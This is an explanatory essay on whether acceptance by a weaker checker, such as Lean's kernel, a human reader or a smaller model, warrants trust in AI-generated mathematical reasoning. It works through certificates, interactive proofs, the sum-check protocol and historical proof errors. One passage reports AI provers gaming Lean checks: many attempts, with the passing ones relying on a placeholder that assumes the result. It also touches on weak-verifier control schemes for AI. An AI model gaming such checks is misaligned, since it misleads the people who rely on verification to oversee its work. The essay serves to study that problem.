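# Should Checkability by a Weak Verifier Be the Standard for Trusting AI Reasoning?

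## The claim that acceptance by a weaker checker is enough

The checkability standard is a proposal that people may trust reasoning from an artificial intelligence (AI) system when a checker weaker than the system accepts it, even if nobody can follow the reasoning or knows much about the system. The idea comes from mathematics and computer science, where checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. It became pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models, around 45% of them with code for a proof-checking program, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a community that rushed to check it by machine.

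### Factoring 8051

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school contest from around 1960, before pocket calculators existed, that allowed five minutes to factor 8051. The obvious method is to try divisors up to the square root, about 90, and even someone who tries only primes has to test twenty-three of them before 83 works. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick like this, began dividing too late and didn't solve the problem. Yet anyone shown 83 and 97 could have confirmed the answer with one multiplication, whether the pair had been worked out or copied.

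The person or system that supplies the pair is the *prover*, and the one that decides whether to accept it is the *verifier*, or checker. A verifier is *weak* if it could not have produced the reasoning it checks. The pair is a *certificate*, meaning extra material that comes with an answer so that the verifier can check the answer. Here the answer is that 8051 is composite, meaning it is a product of two smaller numbers. The verifier only has to check that both numbers in the pair exceed 1 and that their product is 8051.

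A verifier is *sound* if it does not accept false claims or invalid reasoning, except with a stated small probability. The multiplying verifier is sound without that exception. For example, 8053 is prime, so no pair of numbers a prover offers will get the verifier to accept that it is composite. A verifier is *complete* if a prover can always put a correct claim in a form that it accepts. The multiplying verifier is complete for claims that a number is composite, because every composite number is a product of two smaller ones. It cannot verify that 8053 is prime, which takes a different certificate and procedure.

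The claim's terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that bound false acceptance for every strategy the prover could adopt from guarantees that bound only the average error over some set of tasks. Multiplication gives the first kind. With the second kind, the average error can be low even if the verifier fails on the few cases that a clever prover would choose.

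The example of 8051 understates the gap between finding factors and checking them, because a patient student can do both. Pomerance quotes a 1984 speech about the number 2²⁵¹ − 1, which would have taken an estimated 10²⁰ years to factor by traditional search on conventional machines. A Cray supercomputer factored it in 32 hours that February. The five factors fitted on a commemorative plaque, and a person could multiply them by hand to check the result.

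### Proof assistants, and one theorem in Lean

Multiplication settles only one narrow kind of claim, but proof assistants extend the same arrangement to mathematics in general. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a proof that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. A person could in theory do the checking by hand, but there are far too many steps. A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a program can check every step.

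Mathematicians mostly use *Lean*, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its library, *Mathlib*, is a shared, community-reviewed collection of definitions and theorems. Hales reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. An author whose proof needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

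The *kernel* is the small part of a proof assistant that every proof must pass, and the reliability of the whole system depends on it. Lean's reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning. Everything else counts as untrusted search. A language model that proposes proofs can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because a proof gets through only if the kernel accepts it.

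The claim about 8051 looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem composite_8051 :
    ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 := by
  exact ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The top line has the keyword `theorem` and a name that later proofs can use to cite the result. The middle line is the *formal statement*, the theorem written in the proof assistant's language. It means that there exist (∃) natural numbers a and b such that a is greater than 1, and (∧) b is greater than 1, and their product is 8051. The symbols `:= by` separate the statement from the proof. The bottom line is the proof. It gives 83 and 97 as the two numbers, and `by decide` makes Lean check the remaining arithmetic by computation. Lean expands this line into a fully explicit object called a proof term, and the kernel checks that the term proves the formal statement. If 97 is changed to 96, Lean reports an error, since 83 × 96 is 7968.

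An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), an introduction to Lean for programmers, describes `sorry` as a universal proof that closes any goal, even 2 = 3. A command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem will show if `sorry` was used.

### Three kinds of weak verifier

Proposals to trust AI reasoning when it passes a check involve at least three kinds of checker, and "weak" means something different for each.

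A proof-checking program such as Lean's kernel cannot search for proofs, but it checks a finished proof exactly and quickly. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one of the kernels now supplied with Lean checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The kernel is deliberately small because people can audit a small program, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out. Programs vary in how reliable their approval is. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) arranges them on a "trust spectrum", from numerical spot checks, the least trustworthy, through computer algebra systems to Lean, the most trustworthy.

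A human reader can search and invent, but may know less about the subject than the prover, and gets tired. *Trust but Verify* (2026) cites a condition under which a person can act as a language model's verifier, which is that they can confirm valid answers and spot errors within a finite fatigue limit. A given reader may not meet this condition for a given argument.

A smaller language model has less *computing power* behind it. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a strong model learned to write solutions that a weak one could check. The strong model's initial training used about a thousand times as much computation as the weak one's. A model can read ordinary prose, which a kernel cannot. But near the limit of its competence it may reject good arguments or miss flawed ones, as *Trust but Verify* observes, so it is neither sound nor complete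 by default. Evidence that kernels are reliable is therefore not evidence about small models, although both are weak verifiers.

### The argument and its premises

Set out as an argument, the checkability standard has four premises.

1. *Feasibility.* For the claims people care about, a prover can supply reasoning that a weak verifier is able to process.
2. *Soundness.* The verifier does not accept bad reasoning, even reasoning that someone selected because the verifier would accept it.
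3. *Fidelity.* What the verifier checked is what people wanted to know.
4. *Sufficiency.* Trust needs nothing beyond acceptance, such as understanding, reputation or an accountable author.

The conclusion is that acceptance by the verifier warrants trust in the claim, whatever the source of the reasoning.

Soundness and fidelity together let us infer from the verifier's acceptance that the thing we wanted to know is true, and sufficiency then leads from truth to trust. Feasibility hardly matters for a proof that has already passed, but it determines how much of what people want to know the standard can cover. A standard that covered only the factoring of integers would be correct but of little interest. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a proposal for controlling very capable AI, relies on feasibility when it argues that proofs are much harder to discover than to verify. A powerful AI can therefore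 find the proof, and people need to understand only the specification and the verifier's simple code.

The soundness premise includes a clause about selection because an AI system can make thousands of attempts and submit whichever one passes. This process favors attempts that exploit any gap in the checking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit of 44 proofs that compiled in Lean, all from one combination of model and benchmark. The auditors rejected 19 because they relied on a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The mistake was treating "it compiles" as acceptance without looking at the assumptions; the kernel made no logical error. This suggests that the premise has to cover the whole checking procedure and not just the kernel.

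If the theorem about 8051 omitted the conditions 1 < a and 1 < b, Lean would still accept the proof. It would also accept a matching theorem for the prime number 8053, because 1 × 8053 = 8053. Both theorems would be true, but neither would show that its number is composite. The kernel cannot check fidelity, because it compares proofs with formal statements, not with what the author meant. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, concludes that by 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel's verdict and directed their doubts at the formal statement instead. How hard the statement is to check depends on who reads it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) found that roughly ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check that Lean versions of Taylor's own papers were correct. That is close to the best case, because an author was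 reading statements of familiar theorems.

The claim that a weaker checker's acceptance is enough has philosophical defenders. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that an opaque AI combined with a transparent proof checker can give people a priori mathematical knowledge, which does not rest on observation, even when no human could survey the proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, are more guarded. They distinguish the validity of a derivation, the fidelity of the statement and the significance of the result, and hold that a machine can settle only validity. Significance is a doubtful objection to sufficiency, though, because a person can fully trust a theorem that is not interesting. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks that Lean will certify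 that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting. Journals would also judge whether a result is interesting, but the checkability standard is a proposal about correctness.

### Sufficient, necessary or default

People who favour checkable AI reasoning can mean three things by it, and different evidence counts against each.

A verifier's acceptance may be *sufficient* for trusting a claim. The four premises support this view, and a single accepted claim that turns out to be false, or to mean something else, is a counterexample to it.

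Acceptance may be *necessary* for trust, meaning that we should withhold belief unless a verifier accepts. The subtitle of *Provably safe systems*, "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence), suggests this view. The four premises do not establish it, because it also requires that every other ground for trusting an AI system fail. It also makes incompleteness a serious drawback, because correct reasoning that nobody can put into checkable form goes unused.

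Or acceptance may be the *default*, a presumption that other evidence can override, such as a newly discovered bug in the checker or a definition that looks wrong to a specialist. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives advice of this kind in the Xena post, which lists four questions to ask about a body of Lean code before relying on it. Buzzard rejects both the view that a paper with Lean code is definitely correct and the view that Lean verification of AI work means little. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* puts a similar idea in mathematical form, as a policy for deciding when to accept or reject based on a check that takes few resources and when to defer to one that takes more. In that paper "weak" verification means noisy verification, so a kernel would not qualify. A high rate of bad acceptances would refute the default reading, but a single one would not.

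### Rival grounds for trust

Outside mathematics, and mostly inside it too, people trust reasoning on other grounds. One is the prover's *track record*. By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had retracted three of its 722 papers, all for a sign error and none of them with Lean code. That is about 0.4%, but it counts only the errors found in about five weeks. A track record is also an average over past problems, so it is weak evidence about a harder one. A system that misled people only on rare, important occasions could have much the same record as an honest one. Soundness against every prover removes that worry. However, a track record can also support claims for which no certificate exists.

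*Expert endorsement* is how mathematicians have usually decided which results to trust. No researcher can check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and on journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation article. They can build on a formalised result wherever it appeared, and "it doesn't matter who you are", according to slides on Lean's website. But experts can settle questions that certificates leave open. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a digested version of the argument the same day, and the result soon entered the literature. Kallel and El Louadi contrast it with a result that OpenAI released in August with a Lean certificate, whose meaning was still disputed four weeks later.

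The most demanding rival standard is one's own understanding. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's picture of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists belief unless compelled. Lean mechanises the skeptic, and for Friedman a mechanical skeptic is a poor substitute for a human one. He and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* disagree about whether a transparent checker is an authority to which people defer or an instrument that carries out their own methods of evaluation. A mathematician who cites a published theorem without reworking its proof also defers to authority, so Friedman's standard would disqualify expert endorsement along with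 Lean.

The objection is stronger as an account of what a certificate leaves out. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) grants that people can have every reason to trust a certificate for a result in fluid dynamics without having an illuminating account of the mechanism behind it. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that an AI trained only for formal correctness might produce "odorless" proofs, which would pass every check but teach readers less than they expected. If trust means confidence that a theorem is true, neither point counts against the checkability standard. But mathematicians also rely on proofs to learn which methods will work on the next problem, and a kernel's acceptance doesn't help them do that.

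## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

Most of the general support for the feasibility premise comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Its theorems apply to far more than examples like the factors of 8051. They even cover claims for which nobody knows a short written proof, if the verifier can ask questions and accepts a tiny chance of error.

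### Short certificates, and claims that seem to lack them

A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Complexity theorists treat such procedures as efficient. *NP* is the class of claims for which a polynomial-time verifier accepts some short certificate if the claim is true and none if it is false. "8051 is composite" is one such claim.

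*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) illustrates NP with graph coloring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. It is 3-colorable if each point can be given one of three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. A prover who has found such a coloring can show it to the verifier, who only has to check each line once. Finding one can be much harder, because a graph with 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colorings. There are faster methods than trying them all, but none is known to run in polynomial time on every graph. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem. Most researchers think none does, but nobody has proved it, so for NP even the gap between finding and checking is a well-supported conjecture.

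Now suppose that the graph has no 3-coloring. The prover then has no single coloring to display and must show that every candidate fails. It could point out a clash in each of the 5 × 10⁴⁷ attempts, but no verifier could check them all. Four points that are all joined to one another would prove that no 3-coloring exists, but many graphs that need a fourth color contain no such group. Lund and colleagues note that no known prover can convince a skeptical verifier of this kind of claim with ordinary certificates.

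Some negative claims do have short certificates. If only two colors are allowed, a loop with an odd number of points rules out a coloring, because the colors would have to alternate around it. Every graph that cannot be 2-colored contains such a loop. The claim that 8053 is prime is also negative, because it means that 8053 has no pair of smaller factors, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. In both cases someone had to discover a kind of evidence that always exists and is always short. Nobody has found such evidence for the claim that a graph cannot be 3-colored, and most theorists expect that nobody will.

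### What questions and coin tosses add

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, gave the verifier two new abilities. It can toss coins, and it can question the prover, choosing later questions based on earlier answers. In exchange, it tolerates a very small probability of error. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier is still limited to polynomial time. Soundness has to hold against every strategy the prover could adopt, so the verifier needs to trust only that its own coin tosses are random and does not need to trust the prover or know how it works.

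One example uses squares in modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, only remainders after division by 7 count, so 3² = 9 becomes 2. The nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a random number from 1 to 6, say 2, and tosses a coin. On heads, it sends the prover the square of its number, which is 4. On tails, it sends the square multiplied by 3, which is 12, or 5 modulo 7. The prover must then say how the coin landed. If the claim is true, the prover can always do this, because heads always produces a square and tails never does. If the prover had falsely claimed that 2 is not a square, heads and tails would both produce random squares, and the prover could only guess. Over twenty rounds, each with a new number and coin toss, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million.

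Anyone can list the squares modulo 7, but there was no known efficient way to recognize squares modulo a large number whose factors the verifier doesn't know. The factors would have served as an ordinary certificate, so this example does not by itself extend what a verifier can check. Other researchers soon found an example that appeared to do so, an interactive proof that no relabeling of one graph's points turns it into another given graph.

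As Lund and colleagues recall, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs existed for little beyond NP, and in particular that claims like "this graph has no 3-coloring" had no such proofs. Lund's group disproved this on December 13, 1989, according to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir extended their method to all of *PSPACE*, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player in a board game can force a win within a given number of moves. The resulting theorem, written IP = PSPACE, is that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge build on this theorem.

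### The sum-check protocol, worked through

The method behind these results is now known as the *sum-check protocol*. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1, and the verifier checks the total without adding up the terms. The following example is from Justin Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. The polynomial is

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃,

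and the prover claims that its eight values add up to 12. All arithmetic is modulo some prime p that both sides have agreed on and that is larger than any number below. The p remainders form what mathematicians call a *field*, and p is its size.

In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ as an unknown, X, and adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. The sum includes 2X³ four times, X twice (when x₃ is 1), and 1 once (when x₂ and x₃ are both 1), so the prover sends 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to the claimed total of 12. The prover could have made up a polynomial that passes this check, so the verifier picks a random number, here 2, and calculates that the polynomial equals 69 there. The prover must now defend a smaller claim, that g(2, x₂, x₃) adds up to 69 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃.

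In the second round, the prover leaves x₂ unknown and sends 34 + X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The verifier's next random challenge is 3, where the polynomial equals 37. In the third round, the prover sends 16 + 5X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, which add up to 37. The last random challenge is 6, where the polynomial equals 46. No variables are left to sum over, so the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 itself. The two values match, so the verifier accepts.

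Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 13. The honest first polynomial would fail immediately because its values add up to 12, so the prover has to send a different one. The table shows one such attempt.

| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 2 | 71 | 69 |
| 2 | 35 + X | 35 + 36 = 71 | 3 | 38 | 37 |
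| 3 | 16 + 6X | 16 + 22 = 38 | 6 | 52 | 46 |

Each message passes the check on its values at 0 and 1 but commits the prover to another false value. At the end, the prover must claim that g(2, 3, 6) = 52, and the verifier can calculate that the correct value is 46.

A dishonest prover escapes detection only if a challenge falls where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places, a fact Lund and colleagues use in the same way. Since g has degree 3 in x₁ and degree 1 in each of the other variables, at most three challenges in the first round, and one in each later round, would let the prover escape. The chance of escape is therefore at most 3/p + 1/p + 1/p = 5/p, where p is the size of the field. If p is 101, that is about 5%. If p is 2⁶¹ − 1, it is about two in a billion billion. The verifier has to fix the degree limits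 in advance, as *The Sum-Check Protocol* points out, because otherwise a prover could send a polynomial of enormous degree that agreed with the true one at every challenge but one.

It matters just as much that the prover sends its polynomial before learning the challenge. A prover who knew that the first challenge would be 2 could send 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12, which add to the false total of 13, but its value at 2 is 69, the true value. The prover could be honest from then on, and the verifier would accept the false total.

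A sum of eight terms is easy to compute directly. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier still has only 100 short messages to check and one value of g to compute. The protocol can also check claims that no solution exists. A prover and verifier can translate a logical formula into a polynomial by turning "not x" into 1 − x, "x and y" into xy, and "x or y" into x + y − xy. The polynomial equals 1 for each setting that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other, so its sum over all settings is the number of solutions. The claim "this graph has no 3-coloring" becomes the claim that a certain sum is 0, which the verifier can check like any other sum.

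### Checking a proof by reading a few bits of it

Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several others proved the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") in the 1990s. It shows that a prover can rewrite the certificate for any NP claim in a longer format that the verifier can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the certificate is. A correct certificate for a true claim always passes. If the claim is false, anything offered as a certificate fails at least half the time, so twenty independent tests reduce the chance of acceptance to about one in a million.

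Spot checks of this kind would be useless on an ordinary proof, because a single bad line among thousands can ruin the argument, and the checks could easily miss it. The new format spreads the consequences of any error so widely that a few random bits will probably reveal it. As in the sum-check protocol, the prover must commit to the text before learning which places the verifier will read.

### Certificates in working software

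Programmers have used simpler certificates for decades. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, defines a *certifying algorithm* as one that returns a certificate with each output, so that the user can check that a bug has not corrupted that output. Suppose that Ann and Ben are each qualified only for job 1, while Cara is qualified for jobs 1, 2 and 3. A program reports that at most two of them can get a job they are qualified for, and gives "job 1 and Cara" as its certificate. The user can check that every qualification involves either job 1 or Cara. Any two placements must use different people and different jobs, so there can be at most one for job 1 and one for Cara. The user has to understand why the number of placements can't exceed the number of items in the certificate, but not how the program found the certificate or why one always exists for such problems.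 Mehlhorn's lecture slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, make this point about the general method.

Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the principle in 1995 for LEDA, a large library of algorithms. The checkers are often far simpler than the programs they check. *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, by Rizkallah, describes how researchers used a proof assistant to prove some of LEDA's checkers correct. Proving the original algorithms correct would have been much harder.

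Proof-carrying code applies the idea to software from strangers. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* that an operating system publish a safety policy and require anyone who wants it to run a program to attach a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof before running the code. The usual alternative, a digital signature, identifies the supplier but doesn't help if a trusted supplier has made a mistake. The checkability standard for AI reasoning is similar, and it also leaves the hard work of finding the proof to the supplier. It shares a restriction with proof-carrying code, where the proof establishes only that the program obeys the published policy, so a program can pass the check and still be useless.

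### What the theorems do not promise

All of these results apply only to claims already stated in exact terms. Goldreich's *Probabilistic Proof Systems* describes the subject as proofs of "mundane and totally formal theorems", such as the statement that a particular system of equations has a solution. Someone must turn a claim like "this drug is safe" or "this plan will work" into a formal one before any of these protocols can apply to it, and the theorems don't help with that step.

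We also learn little from these results about how much work the prover must do. IP = PSPACE assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. Thaler reports in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that in many applications the prover's work is proportional to the number of terms in the sum. That is practical for a billion terms but not for 10³⁰. An advanced AI system may be much stronger than its verifier and still be far weaker than the prover the theorem assumes. If no physical prover can answer a question, having an efficient verifier for it makes no practical difference.

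Certificates can also be very long. "This Lean statement has a proof of at most a million steps" is an NP claim, with the proof as its certificate, but a true statement may have no proof that short. A certificate that a computer checks easily can still be far too long for a person to read. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp built a verified checker for proofs about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. The checker confirmed that certain networks for up to eight inputs were as small as possible, using an untrusted program's answers to more than 1.6 million subproblems. No person is going to read that many answers, so the certificate is checkable only if "weak verifier" includes a program.

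Cryptography can shorten certificates, but the resulting guarantee is weaker than the sum-check protocol's because it depends on what the prover can compute. According to ZKProof (2020), there is strong evidence that interactive proofs cannot in general be much shorter than the ordinary certificate for an NP claim. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) showed that under certain assumptions every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. Convincing proofs of false claims do exist in Micali's system, and the verifier is safe only because finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. This may well be adequate in practice, but here the prover is supposed to be exceptionally capable, so the assumptions deserve more scrutiny than usual.

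### Whether a tiny chance of error is good enough

For problems outside NP, a weak verifier usually has to accept a small probability of error. Mathematicians have long refused to count probabilistic evidence as proof, and philosophers disagree about whether that refusal is justified.

The standard example is a test for primes that Michael Rabin published in 1980. If a number n is composite, more than three-quarters of the numbers below it are *witnesses*, any one of which proves, by a quick calculation, that n is composite. The test picks numbers at random and declares n prime if none of them is a witness. With thirty picks, the chance that a composite number passes is less than one in 10¹⁸. A witness serves as a certificate that n is composite, but the test provides no certificate when it declares n prime, since it has only failed to find a witness.

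Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, compares this with trial division, which tests whether n is prime by dividing it by every integer from 2 up to its square root. For a large n, trial division takes so many steps that a slip is more likely than a run of bad luck in Rabin's test, so wanting to avoid error cannot explain why mathematicians accept trial division as a proof but not Rabin's test. Wanting to understand cannot explain it either, because trial division hardly shows why a number is prime. Fallis sees no reason to accept a higher total risk of error just to avoid being wrong through bad luck, though mathematicians may especially dislike that. He concludes that none of the epistemic goals proposed so far satisfactorily explains why they treat the two methods differently.

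Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, replies that the test does not give *knowledge*. Someone who knew from the test that n is prime could deduce that no number below n is a witness, including the numbers that were never tried. That would be like knowing before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, and most philosophers deny that long odds alone can give such knowledge. Hamami allows that belief based on the test may still be justified. That is enough for the checkability standard, which is a proposal about when to trust a claim. If a one in 10¹⁸ chance of error were too high for trust, we couldn't trust the hardware that runs Lean either.

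A different objection matters more for the standard. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, grants Fallis's points for the sake of argument and suggests that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*: an expert should be able to become convinced just by considering the steps, without relying on the author's word. A published run of Rabin's test isn't transferable. Suppose an author reports testing 2047 with the ten numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1024, and finding no witness. Every calculation is correct, and if the numbers had been random, a composite number would have had less than a one in a million chance of passing. Yet 2047 is 23 × 89, and the author chose the powers of 2 because none of them is a witness. Readers who see only the list can't tell whether the author chose it this way. Fixing a public list of test numbers in advance doesn't entirely solve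 the problem, because an author who is free to choose which number to test can look for a composite with no witness on the list.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that readers can rerun a randomized test with their own random numbers. Mathematicians already accept proof sketches, which let readers fill in missing steps however they like, so Jackson thinks it arbitrary to forbid readers to fill in a random test. Easwaran had anticipated this suggestion and held that the reader then receives a repeatable experiment and no longer the same argument. Fallis (2013), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts that the community's goals matter but denies that transferability explains a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. Transferability may also be too strict a requirement for ordinary proofs. D'Alessandro, in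 *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, discusses the observation that some acceptable proofs contain real mistakes, which other experts can repair without significant new mathematics.

For primes, Jackson seems to be right in practice, since anyone with a computer can repeat Rabin's test in moments. That test needs no prover, but to repeat a sum-check, a reader has to get the prover to answer new challenges, which may be impractical or impossible. Studying the old transcript isn't enough, because a dishonest one that begins with 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1 and the challenge 2 looks just as good as an honest one. The people who ran the protocol have a guarantee that later readers share only if they trust those people to have chosen the challenges at random. A Lean proof doesn't have this problem, because anyone with the file can run the same check.

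## How well mathematicians catch errors in one another's proofs

Most published mathematics has never passed through a proof assistant, so the checkability standard competes with expert readers, who make mistakes of their own.

A journal usually sends a paper to one or more referees. Scientific American reports that this process takes half a year or more for a typical proof. It also describes a common standard, "accept with minor revisions", under which a proof can pass if its flaws are small and probably easy to fix. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete and fairly often "peppered with small mistakes".

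How much errors in published proofs matter is disputed. In *What is the point of computers?*, Buzzard (2022) says he once thought these errors were a good reason to adopt proof assistants, but later abandoned the argument. Buzzard says that experts know which results they can rely on and that many errors are easy to fix. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for the rate of serious errors, because errors have to be found before they can be counted, and many papers get few careful readers. The well-known failures are better evidence of how errors survive, and for how long, than of how common they are, since they involve results important enough for someone to keep looking.

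### Kempe's two swaps

The four color theorem is the claim that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colors. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879 in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. William Story, one of the journal's editors, read it closely enough to add a note on cases that Kempe had overlooked. The proof stood until 1890, when Percy Heawood of Durham showed that one step fails.

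Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbors. He set that country aside, colored the rest of the map with four colors, and then put the country back. If its neighbors had only three colors among them, the fourth was free. If they had all four, he had to recolor part of the map to free one.

Suppose the returned country has four neighbors, colored red, blue, yellow and green in clockwise order. The red neighbor and all the countries that can be reached from it through only red and yellow countries form what is now called a *Kempe chain*. Swapping red and yellow throughout the chain keeps the coloring valid, because every country that borders the chain is blue or green. If the chain doesn't include the yellow neighbor, the swap turns the red neighbor yellow and frees red for the returned country. If the chain does include the yellow neighbor, then together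 with the returned country it contains a ring that separates the blue neighbor from the green one. The blue-green chain from the blue neighbor can't cross that ring, so swapping blue and green throughout that chain turns the blue neighbor green and frees blue.

All of this is correct. The error comes in the case of five neighbors, where one color appears twice:

| Neighbor, clockwise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
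|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | red | blue | yellow | green | blue |
| After Kempe's two swaps | red | green | yellow | green | yellow |

If the red-yellow chain from neighbor 1 does not reach neighbor 3, or the red-green chain from neighbor 1 does not reach neighbor 4, swapping the two colors in that chain frees red. Otherwise the chains form two rings. The red-yellow ring cuts neighbor 2 off from neighbor 4, so Kempe swaps blue and green in the chain from neighbor 2. The red-green ring cuts neighbor 5 off from neighbor 3, so he also swaps blue and yellow in the chain from neighbor 5. Both blue neighbors have now changed color, so blue is free for the returned country.

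Either swap is safe alone. But both rings contain red countries, so the rings can cross at a red country. The areas they enclose are then no longer separate, and a green country in the first chain can border a yellow country in the second. Doing both swaps turns both of these neighboring countries blue.

Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which this happens. Later mathematicians found examples with only nine. Four colors are enough for Heawood's map, so it refutes Kempe's method but not the theorem. Heawood also used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colors always suffice. Kempe admitted that he could not repair the rest, and the theorem was not proved until 1976, with the help of computers.

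Heawood's map is a certificate, in the sense used for factoring, that the proof contains a mistake. It took eleven years for someone to produce the map, but anyone with colored pencils can check it. Story's note is more worrying, because it shows that at least one attentive reader fixed small omissions in the proof and still missed the large one.

### Voevodsky's errors

Mathematicians have also made comparable mistakes since the Victorian era. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own in a 2014 essay.

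The first error was in a 1993 paper on motivic cohomology, a theory that applies methods from topology to the solutions of polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medalist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was wrong as stated. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications, and he published a corrected account in 2006. He saw the delay as part of a pattern, writing that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments already known to be correct.

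The second mistake lasted longer. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that strict ∞-groupoids, a kind of algebraic structure, could capture the shape of any space up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem was false, with the ordinary sphere as a counterexample. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until the fall of 2013.

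Simpson contradicted the theorem but, unlike Heawood, did not identify the faulty step in the proof, so a reader who compared his paper with the original could not easily tell which was mistaken. By Voevodsky's account, other researchers responded by not using the theorem, and nobody publicly challenged its two well-regarded authors. This partly supports Buzzard's claim that experts know what to rely on, but their knowledge was little help to readers outside the field, who would have found a published theorem with no retraction.

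These experiences led Voevodsky to proof assistants. Errors had gone unnoticed for years in simpler arguments, and he doubted that human readers would catch errors in his newer, more intricate work. He began to use the proof assistant Coq and to develop *univalent foundations*, a new foundation for mathematics that he intended to suit checking by computer.

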